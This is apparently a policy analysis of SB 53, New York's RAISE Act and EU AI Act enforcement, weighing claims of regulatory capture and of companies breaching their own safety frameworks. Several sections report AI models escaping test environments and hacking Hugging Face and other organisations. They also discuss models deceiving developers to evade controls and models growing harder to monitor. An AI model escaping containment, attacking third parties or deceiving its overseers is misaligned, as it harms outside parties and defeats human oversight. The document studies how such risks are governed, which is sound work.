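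Industry pressure may well have weakened the law. But Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill, and legislators could reasonably drop an audit requirement if hardly anyone was qualified to do the audits. The drafts do not show who asked for the changes, so they do not meet Carpenter's test for capture.

### What the companies asked for

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI's position is disputed. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicate rules, and that federal bodies, unlike a state, could run tests involving sensitive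 national security information.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that sponsored the bill, said the letter was an attempt to "gut" SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed the bill and had only suggested harmonizing it with other standards. The text of the letter partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI did not mention SB 53 by name or ask for a veto. But the proposal would have let a company satisfy California by signing another agreement, even if it did not then keep to that agreement.

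OpenAI lobbied for a broad exemption, but the final law contains a much narrower one. The state can accept a federal standard in place of its own incident reporting rules if that standard is at least substantially equivalent. The developer must then meet the federal standard, and failing to do so violates California law. OpenAI's failure to get the broad exemption is some evidence against the idea that the industry controlled the outcome.

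Companies can also influence which options legislators consider. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, and 15 named agenda-setting as a way industry influences regulation. SB 53 is consistent with this. According to its findings, the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice before the legislature made them compulsory.

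The interviews can't show that this was capture. Wei and colleagues conducted the interviews before SB 53 existed, and the results show how many experts believe companies influence policy through a given channel, not how often companies do so or what the law would otherwise have said. Legislators also have good reason to borrow from industry, since practices companies already follow are at least workable.

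### Subpoenas to the bill's supporters

In October 2025 Calvin said that a sheriff acting for OpenAI had served him a subpoena at his home. OpenAI demanded his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The company also asked who funded Encode and whether the group had any contact with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI.

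Tyler Johnston received a similar subpoena in Oklahoma. He founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. He said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, as quoted in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that had received subpoenas.

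Kwon said that the subpoenas were part of the Musk lawsuit, in which Encode had sided with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had ties to competitors. He added that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. Calvin and Johnston both deny taking money from Musk. Some of OpenAI's own staff were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", while agreeing that Musk was out to get the company.

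OpenAI's explanation fits the questions about Musk better than the request for messages about SB 53. But its lawyers might have wanted those messages as evidence of coordination, and litigants are entitled to seek evidence from third parties. The subpoenas also did not sabotage SB 53, because it did not yet bind anyone.

They could still affect enforcement, because SB 53 relies heavily on outsiders to compare what companies promise with what they do. Johnston said that news coverage of the subpoena had led insurance brokers to refuse to cover his organization. A group that can't get insurance may hesitate to accuse a large company, which would make violations harder to detect. A few months later, The Midas Project nevertheless accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Because the group has its own quarrel with OpenAI, its allegations need checking against the documents.

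### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

By July 2026, Lehane (2026) was welcoming the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

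OpenAI wanted California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Under this definition, the monitoring duty would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but not a model that escaped from its test environment without breaking into another system. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

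In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company specializing in AI control systems, said the cost of monitoring could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He saw no contradiction in also thinking the protections might be necessary. Stigler's theory would predict OpenAI's request, but SB 53 exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most of its duties. New rules would hurt start-ups only if the legislature applied the rules to them too.

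### People who moved between policy groups, companies and the state

Several people who contributed to a major study of SB 53 now work for an AI developer or for the state. The study, *Trust but Verify* (2026), is by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. According to its notes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, moved from Carnegie to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, moved from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI. Another writer moved from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

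In the models that Dal Bó reviews, a firm can reward a regulator's silence with a good job later. Cuéllar and Ball were not regulating anyone when they worked on the study, and according to its notes they finished it before they moved. They could still have been influenced, because people may adjust their views to suit an employer they hope to join. But proof of capture would require advice that favored the companies at the public's expense, and the study recommends stronger assessment of developers and fuller reporting of serious incidents. The move to the state agency may even make California less dependent on the companies, since the agency needs people who can judge what the companies submit.

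### What the law requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes any later training of the same model, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

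The law concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The table summarizes the main duties in the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

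| Duty | Who has it | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarize their risk assessments | The public |
| Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
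| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| Let safety staff report dangers and violations without retaliation | All frontier developers | The attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company |

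The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. For each topic, the law only requires the developer to describe its approach. It sets no minimum safeguards and no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The developer also decides how much a model has to change before it needs a new public report.

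Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company weaken a promise, release a model under the weaker promise and tell the public weeks after the release. A court might reject that reading, but the statute doesn't clearly exclude it.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer generally has to report losing control of a model, or the theft of a model's weights, only if the incident leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. Only one kind of incident is reportable without any harm: a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether an event meets that description. The Hugging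 Face attack fell outside the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web, and the public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to disclose it.

SB 53 also tries to make it safer for employees to speak up, as the Volkswagen employee did when he ignored an approved script. Its special protections cover staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, while other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protections do not cover talking to journalists. If a company punishes a covered employee who made a disclosure, the employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported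 a problem.

Large developers that violate the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so.

The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the underlying test records, inspect a company or test a model. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't check them either. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, using only anonymized and aggregated information.

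### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its internal system for rating dangerous capabilities. At that level the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

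OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the rule. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Calvin thought the wording was clear. Gallagher, whose article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents The Midas Project's case, writes that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also thought it was clear.

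OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it and run the tests that decided whether it applied. A court could overrule the company's interpretation, but only if the attorney general sued. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Reading a safety framework the same way would help The Midas Project's argument, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether courts should. The statute excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework.

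In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document names four kinds of risk: cyber offense, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for three of these risks. A model in the top tier for loss of control would outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and its developer could not reliably detect whether the model was evading control.

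OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, did not assign a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The group considered the missing tiers most serious for loss of control, because OpenAI did assess these models under its Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control.

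OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how the company's practices matched particular legal requirements. Nolan and Forlini found it unclear why OpenAI had published the tiers in May and then not used them in its system cards.

The framework's wording helps OpenAI more than the headline allegation suggests. In it, OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but it does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. The allegation is weakest for harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets no tiers for it in the framework and calls its own approach "exploratory", and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. For cyber offense, OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level,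 in an assessment it published under its other framework. Readers could therefore learn roughly how dangerous the company thought the model was, even without a tier.

Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company says it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk and publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports at launch. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it conducts under its framework, along with their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the framework, it should have published a summary. If it didn't, it would have to show that the framework allowed it to skip the assessment. Its best defense might be that it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but the statute makes no exception for exploratory parts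 of a framework.

Even if The Midas Project is right, the penalty would be small. The statute limits penalties to $1 million per violation but doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each of the three releases counted once, the maximum would be $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, and only the three risks with tiers mattered, it would be $9 million. Gallagher compares the $1 million limit with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

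By mid-November 2026 the attorney general had announced no finding on either set of allegations. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In October the California Department of Justice said that the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, but on claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

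SB 53 did help The Midas Project make its case, because anyone can compare a published framework with a published system card. This comparison can reveal omissions in public documents, but it can't show whether OpenAI ran a test improperly or left an incident out of a confidential report, failures that a company would have more reason to hide.

### Do self-written rules reward vague promises?

SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking a promise but not for promising very little. Suppose a company could promise to give every model 50 attempts at each dangerous task, which would cost $5 million per release, or promise "appropriate" testing, which it could satisfy with whatever it already does. If the company cares only about money, it has no reason to make the specific promise. Larger fines would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because they increase the penalty for breaking a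 specific promise without making a vague one any riskier.

Gallagher argues that companies have behaved this way. Anthropic's detailed Responsible Scaling Policy tied particular capabilities to particular safeguards. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a thinner document to satisfy the law. That document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. OpenAI's two frameworks are divided similarly, although OpenAI says that both describe its practices.

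In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had given in to this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, blamed competitors who were racing ahead. Competition alone could explain the dropped commitment, so the thinner document, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, is better evidence of the law's effect.

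In Gallagher's account, the clearest breach was of the most specific promise. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so this broke no California law. But critics could check xAI's promise because it included a number. They would have found it much harder to criticize a company that had promised only to "take honesty into account."

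Google's handling of a model update shows how much a company can gain by deciding when its own rule applies. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google at first said the evaluations of the older model still applied. When The Midas Project asked again, Google said it had carried out additional safety evaluations. It published a report on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a week later, and Gallagher suspects the updated Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

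Companies' frameworks were already vague before the law, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The study appeared before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have caused the low scores. To find out whether SB 53 has made the frameworks vaguer or more precise, someone would have to score the companies' new ones on the same criteria.

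Singer and colleagues defend the law's design in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has made a related argument that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX suggests that even an expert regulator can struggle to keep up with new software.

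The weakness of this defense is that SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The legislature removed the audit requirement, and the Office of Emergency Services mostly receives summaries. The attorney general can investigate, as the subpoena to OpenAI shows, but his office first needs a reason to suspect a violation. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen outside assessment of AI systems and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks need to be.

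Outside audits alone would not solve the problem of vague rules. Gallagher expects that an auditor would find Anthropic had followed its thinner document, because the document is easy to satisfy. The article proposes borrowing from accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. But AI evaluators lack the kind of agreed unit that accountants work with.

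A more modest change would let companies keep choosing their own thresholds but require them to state each one in a form outsiders could test, and to report every new model's result against it. This would have settled most of the argument over OpenAI's missing tiers. The state would not need to know the right threshold. A company could still choose a lenient one, but legislators and customers could compare it with its rivals' and ask the company to explain the difference.

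### New York's stronger version

New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI has backed it and a similar law in Illinois, although The Next Web reports that both have stronger requirements than California's. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, unlike SB 53, requires developers to register with the state. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that fines would reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

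At those rates, it would take 18 fines instead of 50 to cancel out the $50 million that the developer in the earlier example could save by breaking a rule. The shorter deadline would also give companies less time to decide how to present an incident before telling the state. Hochul's office also announced a new unit in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers. That may matter more than the higher fines, because California has no comparable office to question what companies submit. But New York still lets developers write their own frameworks, so they have the same reason as in California to promise as little as they can.

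## The EU AI Act: a voluntary code, late standards and the first information requests

The EU's AI Act, unlike SB 53, sets safety duties that developers can't rewrite. The strictest apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

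Article 55 sets out these duties in less than a page and does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable. Developers therefore need more detailed instructions, most of which are in a code of practice that they are free to sign or ignore.

### How a voluntary code fills in a binding law

Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Some of its measures are specific. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* explains, for example, that developers must use multi-factor authentication and restrict account sharing to protect models from theft.

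The code is much less specific about acceptable risk. Each developer writes its own safety framework, defines its own risk tiers and decides which tier would be too dangerous for release. This is management-based regulation, as in California. But while California's officials receive summaries, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the full framework and a report on each model, normally by the day of release.

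The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for some other harms. The clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that doesn't monitor its models closely may never have to report anything.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office began drafting the code in September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and public authorities. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote *Trust but Verify*. The experts published three drafts and finished in July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

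All participants could comment on each draft, but developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Other participants were mostly limited to written comments and large online meetings. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the workshops gave developers privileged access. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that developers were the main addressees of the code, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. The Act also gives developers a larger role. Under Article 56 the AI Office may invite them to help draw up the code, whereas civil society groups and academics may "support the process".

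Developers knew best whether a proposed test was feasible, but critics who read the minutes afterwards could not challenge a doubtful claim when the chairs heard it. The workshops gave developers better access, but this does not show that they used it to weaken the code.

### What changed between drafts

The most disputed change came in the third draft, published in March 2025. Earlier drafts had required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft made it optional to assess this and other risks to fundamental rights. Signatories still had to assess four risks: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

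Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights and society as a whole. The final code partly met their objection by requiring signatories to consider these wider risks when they look for additional dangers, but only the original four risks are compulsory for every model.

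This change meets part of Carpenter's test for capture, because the Act set a standard for the public interest and the draft departed from it. It is less clear what caused the change, since the companies wanted a shorter list but so did some independent researchers, who worried that a long one would distract from catastrophic risks. The four risks that remained are also probably among the most expensive for frontier developers to assess.

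The final code also requires developers to hire independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a loophole because the developer does the searching and has a say in who counts as qualified.

### Who signed, and what a refusal costs

When the duties took effect in August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers had signed.

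A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. It must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. The guidelines also warn that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Signing has another advantage, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

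The code therefore serves as the yardstick even for companies that rejected it. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. But the Act only requires evaluations, and its preamble allows internal or external testing. The firm commitment to use outside testers is in the code. If the Commission enforces Virkkunen's reading against every developer, Meta could argue in court that it is being held to a commitment it never made.

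But refusing to sign the code also has an advantage for a company that wants to resist. The AI Office knows the code well and can check a signatory's documents against it, but it has to work out from scratch whether a non-signatory's unfamiliar method is adequate. A developer with many lawyers could drag out that assessment.

### Standards that arrived too late

The Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps operate a medical device. The details of these duties are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the Commission orders from Europe's standards bodies. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

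Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, handle this work through a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. National standards bodies send the experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society.

The Commission ordered the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that date, and its first draft standard for the Act did not reach public comment until October 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, arguing that companies needed the standards to comply. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law.

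The amendment took effect in July 2026, days before the original deadline. It postponed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force.

A postponement is better for companies than successful stalling. A firm that would have spent $50 million a year on compliance saves about $67 million from a 16-month postponement, and it can't be fined because it has broken no rule.

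### Explanations for the delay

There is no good evidence that companies delayed the standards, though they had a motive to do so and enough seats on the committee to do it. Their interests also differed. A manufacturer that had already invested in compliance would have wanted a standard quickly, as would a consultant hoping to sell advice on it.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, lobbied for a two-year pause of the AI Act. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause that week, but proposed one four months later.

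The standards were also hard to write. Standards committees usually write down what good engineers already do, but there was little established practice for tasks such as preventing a hiring tool from violating applicants' rights. Existing international standards dealt mainly with risks to the organization using AI, rather than to the people affected, whom the Act is meant to protect. The Commission had also requested the standards a year before the Act was final, so the committee started work on requirements that could still change.

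A shortage of people made this worse. The committee depends on experts paid by other organisations, and large companies can spare them more easily than charities or small firms can. This could explain why the work was slow and why industry had most of the seats. Governments are short of people too. In August 2026 the European Commission cautioned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on member states giving their national authorities enough resources.

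Technical difficulty and a shortage of experts are probably enough to explain why the standards were late, but they don't fully explain the postponement. A company can legally comply without a harmonised standard, although it is then less sure that it has done enough. Article 41 also allows the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadline. The Commission would have needed the same scarce experts to do so, but it had a choice, which industry pressure may well have influenced.

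Although the amendment relaxed some rules, legislators also used it to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026.

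Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a developer. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong answer. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

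Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or, for developers with annual worldwide turnover above €500 million, at 3% of that turnover. According to a law-firm guide on Mondaq, a developer can be fined for breaking its safety duties, and also for ignoring a request, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or obstructing an evaluation.

The EU thus punishes withholding information as severely as the violation it might conceal. In the earlier example, the maximum fine would deter the developer from hiding a past violation if the Commission had at least an 18% chance of catching the withholding. But the Commission may well impose a smaller fine.

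### The first requests

The Commission used Article 91 within a month. It sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before EU authorities, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". All recipients had to answer questions about general-purpose models, and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

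The title of an information request could affect whether a company has to answer it. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies and misleads the Commission. The Mondaq guide describes no such freedom for model developers.

Reports disagree about which companies received which requests. A spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Those figures roughly add up to the spokesman's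 total. The Mondaq guide instead says that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, and it dates the requests to 29 August, three days after Borak had reported them.

It is also unclear whether every leading developer received the safety questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays an interview in which Virkkunen said that some had not, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. In November she said that the requests had gone to all the main AI companies. The guidelines had warned that companies that refused the code could receive more questions than those that signed, but the Commission did not publish a list of recipients, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

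By October, Virkkunen had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had briefed the Commission in July about cases in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They had also voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

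The safety questions covered how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. One question was whether developers ran models in environments the models could not break out of. The Commission also sent instructions on how to carry out external evaluations. Virkkunen explained that models had become so advanced that evaluating them took a high level of expertise and enough time.

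### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no authority over the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

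A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

The Act gives this reading some support, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission has a better argument against companies that signed the code, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. Still, it is uncertain whether a court would let a voluntary promise narrow a legal exemption.

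If the lawyers are right, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months without having to explain anything to the Commission until it released the model. SB 53 is stronger here because it expressly covers catastrophic risks from internal use.

### Incidents that Brussels learned of from the press

On 6 November 2026 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

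Virkkunen explained the questions to the Portuguese journalists a few days later. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act required, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that these two companies and others sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

Her remarks do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. She did not identify the incidents that the Commission had first read about in the press, or the companies responsible for them. A company might have hidden an incident, which would be sabotage. It might instead have been unaware of the incident, decided that it was not serious enough to report, or still been within its deadline when a journalist published the story.

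If companies really did not know, higher fines for withholding would do little good, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Higher fines would even give companies slightly more reason not to look. The Commission would have to require monitoring good enough to detect incidents, and check that it worked. Its questions about monitoring are a start, but the first round covered models already on the market, and the summer's attacks came from models in tests.

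The Commission said in November that it was still analyzing the answers to its first requests. Virkkunen said that requests for information were always the first step and that formal investigations were possible. By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no evaluation under Article 92. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the whole range of powers, including fines and removal from the market.

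That may be too impatient. Three months is a short time for a legal inquiry, and a hasty decision that a court later overturned would weaken the Commission's position with every other developer. But as long as the Commission has only requested information, developers can't tell how likely a fine is.

### What the Commission can check without the firms

The open letter also warns that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in evaluations. How much the Commission could verify on its own depends on what it is checking.

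| Question | What the Commission can learn without the developer | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is a released model? | It can test the version that customers use | A version without safeguards, and proof that the model has not changed |
| How dangerous is an unreleased model? | Almost nothing | Access to the model |
| How many incidents have there been? | Those that victims, whistleblowers or journalists reveal | Complete activity logs |
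| Can models escape from the developer's test environment? | Only that one has escaped, if somebody outside notices | Technical records and staff who can explain them |
| How much computing power did training use? | A rough estimate | Training records |

The Commission has been trying to build its own capacity. The AI Office had more than 140 employees in 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That is about four safety staff for each of the ten or so companies that received the safety questions. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office. Governments insisted that the panel include at least one expert from every member state. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, thought this would make it harder to recruit people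 with direct experience of testing advanced models.

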